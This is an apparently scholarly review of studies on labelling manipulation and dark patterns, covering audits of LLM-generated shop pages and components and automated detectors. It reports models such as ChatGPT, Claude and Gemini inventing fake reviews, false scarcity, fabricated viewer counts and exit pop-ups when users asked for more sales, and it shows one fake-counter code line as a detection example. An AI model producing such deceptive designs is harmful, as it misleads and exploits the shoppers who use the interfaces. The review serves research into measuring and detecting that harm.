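*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 conversations from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants have good reason to manipulate each other. Five trained students labelled every conversation using a manual of definitions. They decided whether each conversation contained mental manipulation and, if so, which of 11 techniques it used. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.429.

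It isn't entirely clear what that number measures, because the paper's formula assumes one label per person for each conversation, but the students could choose several techniques. The number also includes conversations without manipulation, which the students found easier to agree on, so their agreement about the technique alone was probably lower.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of which techniques annotators found hard to identify. Agreement was better for intimidation and persuasion than for denial, accusation and feigned innocence, and the main text reports that annotators found the last three challenging. But according to annotator feedback in an appendix, feigned innocence was generally easy to identify and intimidation was hard. One of these accounts may be a mistake. If both are right, annotators' confidence doesn't reliably predict whether they agree.

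Denial and feigned innocence are hard to label for the same reason as "only 3 left", because annotators may not be able to tell from the transcript whether the claim is true. Someone who denies wrongdoing is manipulating the listener only if they did it, and someone who calls the harm an accident is feigning innocence only if it wasn't one. Annotators can usually recognise intimidation, however, from what the speaker says.

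Poungpeth and colleagues used a longer list of 40 persuasive techniques, many of them harmless, such as logical appeal and encouragement. Their annotators' kappa on chatbot replies was 0.597 averaged over techniques and 0.847 pooled. When the researchers applied the list to 7,657 chatbot turns with an automatic labeller, all but three turns contained at least one technique. For labelling manipulation, the list is a bigger problem than the agreement, because the presence of a technique doesn't separate manipulative text from ordinary advice.

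### Which message sounds warmer?

In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged tone directly. The researchers asked a model for pairs of persuasive texts, changing only the recipient's gender in the request. The model wrote about careers and travel when asked to persuade a brother to learn a language, and about spending quality time together when the recipient was a sister.

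Seven volunteers compared 150 pairs of messages, with two people judging each pair. Eleven paid crowd workers compared 140 pairs of political arguments, with three people judging each pair. They chose which text was warmer or more emotional and which was more practical or direct, and could also say the two were the same. Their instructions were to judge the language rather than its effect on them.

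Agreement on individual pairs of texts was very low. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha "from 0.09 to 20.2", but alpha can't exceed 1, so the upper figure is presumably a misprint for 0.202. Despite the low agreement, the annotators as a group chose the texts for women as warmer significantly more often, and the texts for men as more practical.

Those two results are compatible. Suppose two readers each judge 150 pairs, and on every pair each has a 60% chance of picking the text for a woman as warmer, whatever the texts say. They would agree about as often as chance predicts, so alpha would be close to zero. But about 180 of their 300 answers would favour the texts for women, far more than random guessing would be likely to produce. Labels this noisy could still help compare two models, but not judge a particular banner.

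The low alpha also reflects how little many of the pairs differed. One model wrote both texts in a pair in response to nearly identical requests, and the instructions discouraged annotators from answering "the same". People might agree much more when comparing the tone of a bland cancellation message with that of a guilt-inducing one.

### Does agreement depend on how concrete the label is?

At first sight, agreement seems to fall as the labels become vaguer. It was highest for narrowly defined sales strategies (average kappa 0.87), followed by scripted dark patterns (0.78), persuasive techniques (0.60), mental manipulation (0.43) and warmth of tone (alpha of about 0.1 to 0.2).

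But the annotators' familiarity with the project follows almost the same order. The two people who developed the codebook, through several rounds of coding and discussion, appear to have also coded the book descriptions. In *AI Watchdog*, the lead authors coded the sample. Next in familiarity are two expert annotators, then five trained students, then volunteers and crowd workers. People who have argued over a definition for weeks share unwritten assumptions, so they could agree well even on quite vague labels. Comparing the studies can't separate the two explanations. The comparison also mixes different agreement coefficients, and the persuasive-technique figure may measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their answers.

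Comparisons within a study are more useful, because the same annotators apply every label. For the book descriptions, "understated description" has the lowest kappa and is also one of the vaguest labels, since it depends on how much effort a text shows. But the annotators agreed on all 75 descriptions for "positive amplification", which is also a matter of degree because it covers language that makes a book sound more appealing than its catalogue entry warrants.

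The difference may be that annotators can point to the words that justify positive amplification, such as "masterpiece" or "must-read", while an understated description lacks such words. People labelling interfaces have the same trouble with patterns that consist of an omission. The reality-show results also fit this explanation, if the agreement figures are right, because a threat appears in the transcript, while the evidence that a denial is false may not. Agreement therefore seems to depend more on whether particular words justify a label than on whether the label sounds concrete.

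One result doesn't fit this explanation. The *AI Watchdog* script for anthropomorphization required the chatbot to claim a memory or a physical sensation, which ought to be easy to spot, yet the coders confirmed only nine and eight of 11 such turns. The chatbot may have left the claim out of some of them. The co-writing study doesn't clearly test the explanation either, because its low kappa for sycophancy may partly reflect how common sycophancy was.

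The labels can't fully explain the lower agreement on chatbot replies, because annotators used the same list of techniques on Reddit comments and agreed far more often. Poungpeth and colleagues report an averaged kappa of 0.906 for those comments. The comments may have been easier to label because people use persuasion techniques less densely, since only 63% of the human comments in the full study contained any. The annotators may also have had more practice by then, if they labeled the comments second.

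Rare labels make all of these comparisons less certain, and ranking the labels by kappa means little except for the common ones. Annotators had no disagreements on positive amplification and 12 on understated description, a gap large enough to take seriously. The order of most of the labels in between could easily change with a new sample.

### How much of this is about marketing copy?

Of the newer studies, only the e-book study measured agreement on sales text. Its sample was 75 descriptions that chatbots wrote in conversation, all for one kind of product. The brand-bias turns in *AI Watchdog* resemble advertising, but its sample included only 13.

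Yada and colleagues published an older dataset of real shop text in *Dark Patterns in E-commerce* (2022) to train and test automatic detectors. They combined the 1,818 deceptive examples from *Dark Patterns at Scale* with ordinary text from the same shopping sites, which served as clean examples. The deceptive examples keep their labels from the 2019 study, so they add no new evidence about agreement. The clean examples may also include deceptive text that the original crawl missed.

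Much of the other labelled text comes from news and politics. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) describes several shared tasks on persuasion, which are competitions where every team builds a program for the same labelled data. SemEval 2023 Task 3 used online news articles in several languages, with persuasion techniques marked paragraph by paragraph. A workshop on Slavic languages extended the SemEval taxonomy to parliamentary debates and social media, and DIPROMATS 2024 looked for propaganda in diplomats' posts on X. These projects offer tested ways to organise annotation, but their labels describe attempts to change opinions, so categories such as false deadlines or hidden renewal fees would be of little use in them.

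Modzelewski and colleagues had models rewrite persuasive texts from such collections. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the results, and both accepted 88.2% as faithful to the original content, persuasive and in line with the instruction. On the persuasion criteria alone, the figure was 97.7%. This confirms that models write persuasive text on request. It is weak evidence that people can tell persuasive text from other text, because every item was supposed to be persuasive and annotators could have scored 100% by approving everything without reading it.

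None of these text studies measured agreement on the short copy that models write for interfaces, such as button labels, renewal notices and cancellation messages. Short copy might be easier to label, because there is less text to search and a phrase like "No thanks, I hate saving money" is easy to spot. It might also be harder, because a five-word banner gives an annotator almost no context. For claims about stock, prices and deadlines, a benchmark can give annotators the relevant facts. For guilt and pressure, it would need several readers from outside the project to judge each piece of copy, and it should report how many chose each label.

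## What have audits of AI-generated interfaces found, and how far do the results depend on the scheme?

Two research teams have had AI models write parts of online shops and then labelled the results for deceptive design. One team found it on every finished web page, and the other found it in 56% of components. Both figures depend on what the researchers asked the models for, what evidence the annotators saw and which patterns the labelling scheme included.

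### Twenty shop pages from ChatGPT

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, recruited people online to build pages for an invented shoe shop using the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o and switched to a smaller model at the usage limit. Ten participants built a product page showing the shop's own sneaker, "The Schu", beside other brands, and another ten built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. After producing a first version, participants asked ChatGPT twice to change it so that more customers would choose The Schu or sign up.

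The researchers wanted ChatGPT to make the design decisions, so they accepted only "neutral" prompts. These could not name a design element such as a button or a colour, ask for an operation such as enlarging or highlighting, or use words like "force". The team discarded 30 of the 50 sessions it collected, for breaking this rule or for other faults such as missing answers. The accepted prompts still clearly put the shop's interests first, and included a request to "make people more tempted to sign up".

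Three of the researchers labelled the pages together, starting from Gray and colleagues' 2024 ontology. One shared a screen and led the discussion, and they talked through each disagreement until they reached a decision. A researcher then checked that the team had used the labels consistently. Because the three worked together, there are no independent labels from which to calculate an agreement coefficient. The same is true of the Android apps that Di Geronimo and colleagues labelled in pairs.

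Six of the 20 first versions contained a deceptive design. After two requests for more sales or sign-ups, all 20 pages did, with a mean of 5 patterns and a maximum of 9. One page's only pattern at first was an animated product banner. By the end it also had invented reviews, low-stock messages, limited-time offers and a table comparing The Schu, which had a definite price, with rivals whose price range was undefined.

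The increase from the first version to the last is more informative than the 100%, because the same people applied the same list to both versions. But the study had no comparison group that asked for two rounds of changes without a sales goal, so some of the increase may have come from adding more to the page each time.

The average of five also depends on four patterns that the researchers added to the ontology while labelling: possibly fake discounts, placing a product first, comparisons based on invented data, and disguised sign-ups. These make up 30 of the 101 instances on the final pages, and without them the average would be about 3.6. Discounts account for 18 of the 30, but ChatGPT had invented all the prices, so nobody could say whether a discount was fake. Placing the shop's own shoe first is also ordinary retail practice.

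ChatGPT was open about its methods, listing "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof" in one reply. The closest it came to a warning was a remark that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their page. When the researchers asked directly about morality, four objected to the fake reviews or the pressure on customers.

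### The check on other models

Krauß and colleagues then gave the prompts from five of these sessions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows the number of deceptive designs on each final page.

| Session that supplied the prompts | ChatGPT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page, high count | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Product page, high count | 9 | 5 | 1 |
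| Newsletter sign-up, high count | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Product page, low count | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Newsletter sign-up, low count | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Heise online's *Generated online stores* reported that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic "cheat particularly often". That ranking is based on five pages per model. The researchers chose three sessions in which ChatGPT had produced the most patterns and two in which it had produced the fewest, which distorts the ranking. Some of ChatGPT's high counts were probably due to chance, so another model given the same prompts would tend to score lower even if it were no better. In the two low-count sessions, Claude produced six patterns in total and ChatGPT five.

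Gemini's counts were also low because it sometimes recommended changes, including pop-ups for visitors about to leave, without putting them into the code. A scheme that scored the advice along with the page would have rated Gemini worse. Claude gave the only explicit warning about ethics and legal compliance. The warning came in one of its five sessions, after it had implemented what it called "several aggressive tactics".

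### 1,080 components from four models

Chen and colleagues directly prompted GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 to make 15 types of shop component, including deal banners, membership cancellations and search panels. One version of the prompt mentioned nobody's interests, one stressed user interests, such as efficiency and low friction, and one stressed business interests, such as larger orders and returning visitors. Each model produced six outputs for each component type and prompt version, for a total of 1,080 components, each with a design rationale.

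The annotators used the 2024 ontology. Their initial disagreement was high, so they revised their handbook. Krippendorff's alpha with Jaccard distance then averaged 0.82, just above the level Krippendorff considered good.

Counting a pattern only if at least two of a component's three annotators marked it is a reasonable compromise, but it affects the measured rate. If each annotator independently noticed 80% of the real patterns, requiring one annotator's mark would count 99% of them, requiring two would count 90%, and requiring all three would count 51%. Stricter rules also remove more false labels, so no rule is guaranteed to give the true prevalence.

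The mix of components may have made high agreement easier to reach. Deal banners usually contained something deceptive, while search panels rarely did. In a sample split evenly between the two, two annotators could each mark 90% of the banners and 10% of the search panels as deceptive, choosing at random within each type. They would agree on 82% of the components and have a kappa of 0.64 without looking at the designs. An alpha of 0.82 is clearly better than that, but agreement within each type of component would be a tougher test.

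Overall, 603 of the 1,080 components (55.8%) contained at least one deceptive design.

| Group | Components with a deceptive design | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stressing user interests | 168 of 360 | 46.7% |
| Prompt with no stated interest | 189 of 360 | 52.5% |
| Prompt stressing business interests | 246 of 360 | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 125 of 270 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 151 of 270 | 55.9% |
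| Grok 3 Beta | 163 of 270 | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 164 of 270 | 60.7% |

Stressing business interests raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points over the plain prompt, far more than chance would explain. Stressing user interests lowered it by 5.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The business prompt did not ask for tricks, so its effect agrees with the ChatGPT study, where the patterns became more common once participants asked for more sales. But each kind of interest had only one wording. The six repetitions measure how much a model's answers vary for that wording, and a different sentence about larger orders could have had a weaker or stronger effect.

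The differences between models are less clear. DeepSeek-V3 had a significantly lower rate than Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other pair differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. The two highest rates came from the models built for step-by-step reasoning, and Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may help a model produce more sophisticated deception. The evidence for this is thin, because the study compared only two reasoning models with two others, and neither reasoning model had a significantly higher rate than GPT-4.1. A ranking of companies also carries over poorly between studies, since Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest counts in the ChatGPT study and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate here.

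### Colour psychology

Much of the total comes from one disputed kind of pattern. The annotators recorded 1,061 instances of deceptive design. Of these, 671 were interface interference, including 226 instances of colour psychology, the use of colour to produce a feeling such as urgency or excitement.

If colour psychology were not counted, between 35% and 56% of components would still have a deceptive design. Since a pattern counts once per component, at most 226 components could have been included for colour alone. Removing all of them would leave 377 of 1,080, or 35%. The real figure is probably well above 35%, because a brightly coloured button is often also larger or more prominent than the alternative and would still count for that reason. Calculating the exact figure would require the labels for each component.

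It is debatable whether colour psychology belongs on the list. A red "Buy now" button might attract more clicks, but shoppers can see it, and most shops use a strong colour for their main button. Under the welfare-based definition, the colour counts only if it benefits the shop at the shopper's expense. A large green "Keep my benefits" button beside a small grey link meets that test more easily than a red button on its own.

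Counting rules also affect the total for interface interference. The published counts for the four models add up to 512 instances, not 671. The lower total may count the category once per component, even when a component contains several specific patterns of that kind. Either method is defensible, but studies can only be compared if they use the same one.

### When the rationale is part of the evidence

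Chen and colleagues identified many of the deceptive designs from the models' explanations, including some in components that looked harmless. They say this may be why they found so much colour psychology and forced registration when earlier work had not. For example, a model's explanation might describe a brightly coloured button as promoting a "beneficial action" when that action mainly benefits the shop.

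A model's rationale can settle facts about behaviour, but the motives given in it are a weaker basis for a label. If two models produce the same orange button, and one rationale gives the reason for the colour as to "create urgency" while the other describes the button as "accessible", the scheme could label only the first as manipulative. It would then favour models that leave such motives out of their rationales.

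Krauß and colleagues labelled the patterns in the pages and analysed ChatGPT's explanations separately, finding between three and nine persuasive strategies in each final reply. The separation wasn't complete, because they also used ChatGPT's stated aims to help justify the four patterns they added to the ontology.

To measure how much the rationales matter, annotators could label each component before and after reading its rationale. A benchmark could publish both rates, and a model's ranking would be more credible if it stayed the same under both.

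### Static components and whole pages

The shop components contained no JavaScript, the code that makes a page respond to users, so annotators could see a countdown timer but not whether it restarted, and they could not follow a cancellation from one screen to the next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden some deceptive designs. The rationales partly make up for the missing behavior, but a model's description of a trigger does not show that the trigger would work as described.

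The ChatGPT pages did include JavaScript, and some of their patterns needed it. ChatGPT wrote pop-ups that appeared when visitors moved the mouse towards the tab's close button. Claude produced a "40% off" badge that moved with the cursor. A static audit would miss the pop-ups and treat the moving badge as an ordinary discount badge.

Scoring single components also misses patterns that appear on whole pages. Testimonials appeared on 11 of the 20 final ChatGPT pages, but Chen and colleagues observed none in their components. They suggest that a model writing a single component has little room for such extras. A low rate of fake reviews in a component benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would invent them for a complete shop.

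The choice of components makes a large difference too, as an earlier version of the audit shows particularly well.

### Why did the earlier version find less?

In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported that 115 of 312 components (37%) contained a deceptive design. They changed much more than the sample size between the paper's two versions.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
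|---|---|---|
| Components | 312, of 13 types | 1,080, of 15 types |
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, CodeLlama | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Scheme | Six general characteristics | Ontology with specific patterns |
| Evidence | Screenshots | Designs and rationales |
| User-interest prompt | 33.7% | 46.7% |
| No stated interest | 36.5% | 52.5% |
| Business-interest prompt | 40.4% | 68.3% |
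| All prompts | 36.9% | 55.8% |

The rise in the last line could reflect either more deceptive models or the change in scheme, because the later annotators had a more detailed list and could use the models' explanations. Relabelling the old components with the new handbook would show how much of the increase comes from the models, although the old components have no such explanations.

In the earlier version, three designers labelled every component using the six characteristics that Mathur and colleagues had set out by 2021, such as "covert" and "restrictive". They met after the first 30 components, adjusted the scheme slightly, and decided the final labels by majority vote. They kept discussing controversial labels as a group while they worked, and they published no agreement coefficient. One disagreement was whether a single component could show "disparate treatment", since it has no separate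 groups of users. They eventually applied the label to discounts for people who sign up or who are about to cancel.

Four of the 13 component types accounted for most of the cases. Deceptive designs appeared in 92% of newsletter sign-ups, 88% of discount offers, 75% of membership sign-ups and 67% of sales banners. Across these four types, 77 of 96 components (80%) contained deceptive designs, compared with 38 of 216 (18%) across the other nine. Nobody knows what mix of components real developers ask for, so an average that weights all 13 types equally reflects the researchers' list more than everyday use.

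A few labelling conventions also had a large effect. The designers counted 41 sign-up boxes and other pop-ups as restrictive because they had no close button. If the scheme had treated the missing button as a usability problem instead, the overall rate would have been between 24% and 37%, depending on how many of those components also had another pattern.

Many other labels concerned missing information. The designers recorded 24 newsletter or membership sign-ups without terms of service or a privacy policy, and 19 urgency messages such as "flash sale" without a deadline. The prompts contained no policies or deadlines. One was only a request for "a widget that displays banners with current deals or sales", and the general instructions were to write realistic text instead of placeholders. The labels aren't unfair, since a model could still have added a link to the terms or marked the end date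 for the developer to fill in, but they partly measure how the models handled missing facts. A brief with real prices and dates, as suggested for sales copy in the previous section, would show whether the models leave out information they have.

The two versions' results for business prompts conflict less than they seem to. The effect in the earlier version was small and not significant, but with 104 components for each prompt, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points lower to 17 points higher. The later version's increase of 15.8 points falls just inside that interval.

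### Do models deceive more than human designers?

Chen and colleagues compared their 1,080 components with human-made shops from the 2019 crawl behind *Dark Patterns at Scale*. They found that models used social engineering less often than human designers but produced more interface interference and forced action. They suggest that models default to attention-grabbing elements, while people use them more selectively.

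The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the crawl analysed only text. It would have missed most uses of colour psychology and visual prominence, two of the main forms of interface interference in the generated components. Even if human designers and models used colour in the same way, this method would find more interface interference in the models' work. The researchers also had to map the crawl's patterns onto the categories of a different taxonomy.

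The overall rates are also hard to compare. The crawl found deceptive designs on about 11% of shopping sites, while 56% of generated components contained them. But the crawl counted whole sites, and it searched only the pages leading to the checkout. The generated components included membership offers and cancellations, which would mostly be on other pages. Annotators also had no rationales from the human designers to read.

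A fair test would collect human-made components of the same 15 types, remove anything that reveals their origin, and mix them with the generated ones. The same annotators would then label both sets using the same evidence. Until somebody does this, it remains possible that models only reproduce what the average online shop does, though that would still matter to developers who expected better.

### Prompts meant to reduce deception

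In a second study, Chen and colleagues tried three new instructions on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models with the lowest and highest rates. They used six component types, two each from the top, middle and bottom of the earlier ranking. The first instruction was to avoid deceptive or manipulative design patterns. The second gave six rules describing what deceptive designs do, such as hiding important information. The third gave 12 rules based on human values, including privacy, informed consent and helping users "feel calm and in control".

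This produced 216 new components, 72 for each instruction. The researchers compared them with the matching components from the first study. The last column of the table shows the sum of the published counts of individual patterns.

| Instruction | Components with a deceptive design (of 72) | Share | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 54.2% | 69 |
| User interests | 41 | 56.9% | 73 |
| Avoid deceptive patterns | 35 | 48.6% | 57 |
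| Rules defining deception | 33 | 45.8% | 44 |
| Human values | 28 | 38.9% | 45 |

The researchers conclude that their user-centred prompts reduced deceptive design and that the human values prompt worked best, but their data are weak evidence for either claim. A test across all five conditions gave p = 0.21, so differences this large could easily arise by chance. The 95% interval for the human values prompt, compared with no instruction, runs from about 1 point worse to 31 points better. The study would have needed around 160 components for each instruction, more than twice as many as it had, to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 15 points.

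The whole reduction from the human-values instruction also came from one model. Gemini went from 22 deceptive components out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek stayed at 17, so an instruction that works for Gemini may do nothing for another model. DeepSeek's count was higher with the user-interest prompt, at 22.

Which instruction performs best depends on how the results are scored. The human-values instruction produced clearly the lowest share of components with any deceptive design, but almost as many instances of deceptive design as the rules defining deception, because its deceptive components contained slightly more patterns on average (1.6 against 1.3).

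The scheme could have favoured both instructions. The rules defining deception paraphrase the ontology's top-level categories. Annotators labelled the designs with those same categories, so the model received a summary of the marking scheme. This is a legitimate way to improve a design, but it doesn't show that the model would also avoid tricks outside the scheme. The human-values instruction probably changed the rationales as well as the designs. Models given it wrote about "avoiding deceptive labels" and chose calmer colours, and annotators who read such explanations may have judged borderline components more leniently.

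The user-interest prompt might have had the opposite problem, since a model can follow it faithfully and get a worse score as a result. It specified highly visible functions and little friction, and some models then justified bright gradients on sales banners as "high visibility and high contrast".

Reusing the old components as the comparison group adds another uncertainty, because the annotators may have become slightly more lenient by the second study. That would make all three new instructions look better than they were. Having annotators score old and new components in one batch, without knowing which instruction produced each, would remove this uncertainty.

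### Newer models and app builders

The audited models were released between 2023 and 2025 and have all since been replaced, so the published rates are not a guide to what a developer would get today. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes substantial improvements over earlier models in building complete custom interfaces. Newer models could produce more working timers and exit pop-ups, or they could be better at leaving them out where they don't belong.

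The audits also provide little evidence about app builders, which turn a description into a finished website. According to *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), people type a loose idea into these tools, the model fills in the layout and content with its own assumptions, and people then review the result and ask for changes. Of the two audits, only the ChatGPT study included that last step. Most of its deceptive designs appeared there, so an audit with only one request per component would have missed them.

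No audit with results for current models or app builders seems to have appeared yet. *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (Lin, 2026) proposes an audit of the coding tool Cursor, the interface generator v0 and the website builder Framer AI. Each tool would produce 50 designs for each of four kinds of prompt, making 600 in all. The prompts range from a plain request for a subscription upgrade to an instruction to create a cancellation flow that is "as difficult as possible". The plan also includes a severity index for ranking the tools.

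The last kind of prompt would be a useful addition, because neither existing audit tested whether models refuse an openly manipulative request. A weakness of the labelling plan is that people would check only the designs that software had flagged for low contrast, unequal buttons or suspicious keywords, so a pop-up without a close button could pass as clean. To estimate how many such cases the software misses, the reviewers would also have to label a random sample of the designs it did not flag.

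## How well do automated detectors work on interfaces and code, and where do they fail?

A program can check thousands of pages in the time a person needs for a few dozen. The best detectors do well on tricks visible on a single screen, such as an oversized button, but they often miss information that a page leaves out and burdens that build up over several pages. Results depend heavily on whether the detector examines a page's source code, a screenshot, or a recording of someone using the page.

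### Code, screenshots and recordings

Suppose a model writes a product page that displays "27 people are viewing this now". The script behind the message contains this line:

`viewers = Math.floor(Math.random() * 30) + 12`

`Math.random()` returns a random number between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by 30, rounding down and adding 12 gives a whole number from 12 to 41, regardless of how many people are on the page. Anyone who reads the code can see that the figure is made up, but in a screenshot it looks exactly like a real count. A recording helps only a little, because a real count would also change each time the page loads. After many visits, a tester might notice that the count never falls below 12, even late at night.

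*Dark Patterns at Scale* examined the source code of every shopping site in its crawl that displayed viewer counts or similar notices. It found 29 deceptive notices, most of them using random numbers, on 20 sites. It also found false stock levels on 17 sites, 16 of which lowered the number on a fixed schedule. The study had to ignore viewer counts and similar notices that came from a shop's server, because the code that produces them never reaches the browser.

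In generated code, the random number may also be a placeholder, like an invented stock level. A comment such as "replace with live count" would suggest that it is, but the page would still deceive shoppers if the developer published it unchanged.

| Trick | Source code | Screenshot | Recorded interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer count made up in the browser | Plain | Invisible | Suspicious after many visits |
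| Viewer count made up on the server | Invisible | Invisible | Suspicious after many visits |
| Large green button above a small grey link | In the styles, but hard to judge | Plain | Plain |
| Countdown that restarts | Plain if the script is in the page | Invisible | Plain if the recording is long enough |
| Cancellation that ends at a phone number | Plain if every page is available | Only on the last page | Plain |

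*Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (Soe, Santos and Slavkovik, 2022) compared pictures, text and lists of measured features as inputs for detection. A picture doesn't record the order of events, so it can hardly show nagging, and text alone leaves out colour and position. A feature list can include behaviour, such as the number of clicks needed to refuse, but somebody has to collect the values. For generated interfaces, another source is the model's design rationale, which Chen and colleagues used despite its weaknesses as evidence of motive.

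For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine people who work in or alongside regulatory bodies in the EU. They found that investigators need a detector to connect a design to a legal violation, and that help finding behaviour not immediately visible on the interface would be useful. A screenshot labelled "interface interference" doesn't make that legal connection or reveal hidden behaviour. Agencies can also pursue comparatively few cases, and faster detection would not change that.

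### Rules and text classifiers

The simplest detectors measure a page and compare the results with fixed limits. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) describes a tool that opens pages in an automated browser and applies three rules. It flags elements whose size multiplied by colour contrast is more than two standard deviations above the page's average, tasks that take more than three extra clicks, and close buttons that are less than 30% opaque or outside the visible area. Pandey tuned the limits on 500 harmless pages to keep false alarms below 5%.

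These rules might not detect that the cancellation dialog from the first section has no close button, because a rule about a button's opacity applies only when there is a button.

Pandey's tool includes a text classifier, trained on 12,000 labelled phrases, that estimates the probability that a passage is coercive or misleading. The tool flags the passage if that probability is at least 0.75 and the text is either clearly negative in tone or dense with time-pressure words.

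The best classifier that Yada and colleagues tested on their 2022 dataset of text from shopping sites was 97.5% accurate. But the dataset labels messages about stock levels as deceptive whether or not they are true, so the classifier can't distinguish true messages from false ones.

Pandey reports a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88 for a detection tool tested on 2,100 webpages, half of them with dark patterns. That recall means the tool missed 12% of the deceptive pages, although the paper puts false negatives at about 9%. The precision implies false alarms on about 9% of the clean pages, above Pandey's 5% target. If only 11% of the pages were deceptive, the share of shopping sites with dark patterns in the 2019 crawl, more than four in ten flags would be wrong at the same error rates. Despite the paper's title, Pandey describes the test pages only by industry and doesn't say whether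 AI generated them.

### Training on disputed labels

A detector that learns from annotated examples also learns from the annotators' disagreements. Soe and colleagues trained theirs on the 300 cookie notices whose two reviewers had agreed only 67% of the time. For each strategy, they labelled each notice according to whether neither, one or both reviewers saw the strategy, rather than forcing a decision. They described each notice by features such as its position, its word count and the number of clicks needed to refuse. They then used two thirds of the notices to train a model that combines many small decision trees to predict the labels, and tested it on the rest.

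The baseline for these results is random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. A program that always gives the most common label would be a fairer baseline.

| Strategy | Notices flagged by neither, one, both | Accuracy of the detector | Accuracy of always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging | 229, 68, 3 | 72% | 76% |
| Obstruction | 50, 121, 129 | 50% | 43% |
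| Sneaking | 186, 114, 0 | 69% | 62% |
| Interface interference | 55, 109, 136 | 57% | 45% |
| Forced action | 181, 88, 31 | 63% | 60% |

The detector did worse than always guessing the same label on nagging, and clearly better only on interface interference. With about 100 test notices, gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Even these results relied partly on people, because two of the detector's features came from reviewers' comments on how clear the notice was. A reviewer who found a notice confusing would also have been more likely to label it deceptive.

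Soe and colleagues call this a negative result and point out that if people have to examine each notice to supply the features, they might as well look for dark patterns directly. Keeping the disagreement in the data was still sensible, but the label "one reviewer saw it" mixes borderline notices with obvious tricks that the other reviewer overlooked, and no feature of the notice can separate the two. More reviewers per notice would help, because a detector could then learn to predict the share who object.

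### From icons to multimodal models

Detectors based on computer vision start from screenshots. The main early ones, AidUI and UIGuard, date from 2023. Mansur and colleagues built AidUI to work in four steps:

1. An image-recognition model finds telltale icons, such as rating stars, switches that are already on, and advert markers. The researchers trained it on 16,320 artificial examples, which they made by pasting icons onto pictures of app screens.
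2. The program divides the screen into segments and extracts the text.
3. It matches the text against templates and compares the brightness, size and position of neighbouring segments.
4. It combines the clues. Rating stars suggest nagging, for example, but an icon is never enough on its own.

AidUI had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.67. Researchers usually combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

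F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

AidUI's F1 was 0.65 over its ten single-screen patterns and 0.82 for the five easiest.

UIGuard extracts the elements of an app screen and how they relate to each other, then looks them up in a table of rules. *Detecting Deceptive Dark Patterns in E-commerce Platforms* (2024) reports a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.77 for UIGuard.

DPGuard, a 2025 detector by Shi and colleagues, replaces most of the rules with trained models. An image classifier first decides whether a screenshot contains anything deceptive. Screenshots it flags then go to GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text, with a definition of each pattern. The researchers had the model rewrite the prompt over 25 rounds, testing new versions on batches of about 100 labelled screens. This long search raised the average F1 across categories only modestly, from 0.35 to 0.41.

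For the simpler task of deciding whether a screen is deceptive at all, Shi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.88 for their classifier, 0.73 for AidUI, 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for UIGuard. This ranking is not fully reliable, because the published precision and recall values imply that the systems were tested on different mixtures of screens, with about 16% deceptive for GPT-4o, 54% for AidUI and 48% for the classifier. On the classifier's mixture, GPT-4o's precision would have been about 75% instead of 38%, which would have put its F1 above AidUI's but still below the classifier's.

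The complete system had a pooled F1 of 0.73 on phone apps and 0.50 on websites. These figures count "no deceptive pattern" as a category, which makes up 42% of the phone data and is the easiest to get right. Averaged over categories, F1 was 0.44 on phone apps and 0.35 on websites. The older rules still did better in some cases. On phone screens, UIGuard scored 0.94 for detecting close buttons that are too small, while DPGuard scored 0.49, probably because a size limit identifies these buttons more reliably than a general impression of the screen.

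### An agent that works through websites

Sun and colleagues tested a detector that can follow a process from page to page. Their agent combines GPT-5 with browser-control software and receives screenshots and the page's HTML. It goes through the same data-broker request process as the human annotator, then answers yes or no for each of eight patterns. It also records where it found the pattern, the element responsible and its reasons.

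The researchers compared the agent's answers with human labels for 100 brokers, using four prompts. The first contained the task and the definitions. The second added an auditor role, the third added worked examples, and the fourth added step-by-step reasoning.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions | 61.0% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 78.1% |
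| With auditor's role | 49.9% | 73.3% | 59.4% | 71.1% |
| With role and examples | 79.9% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 95.8% |
| With role, examples and reasoning | 88.0% | 74.4% | 80.7% | 98.5% |

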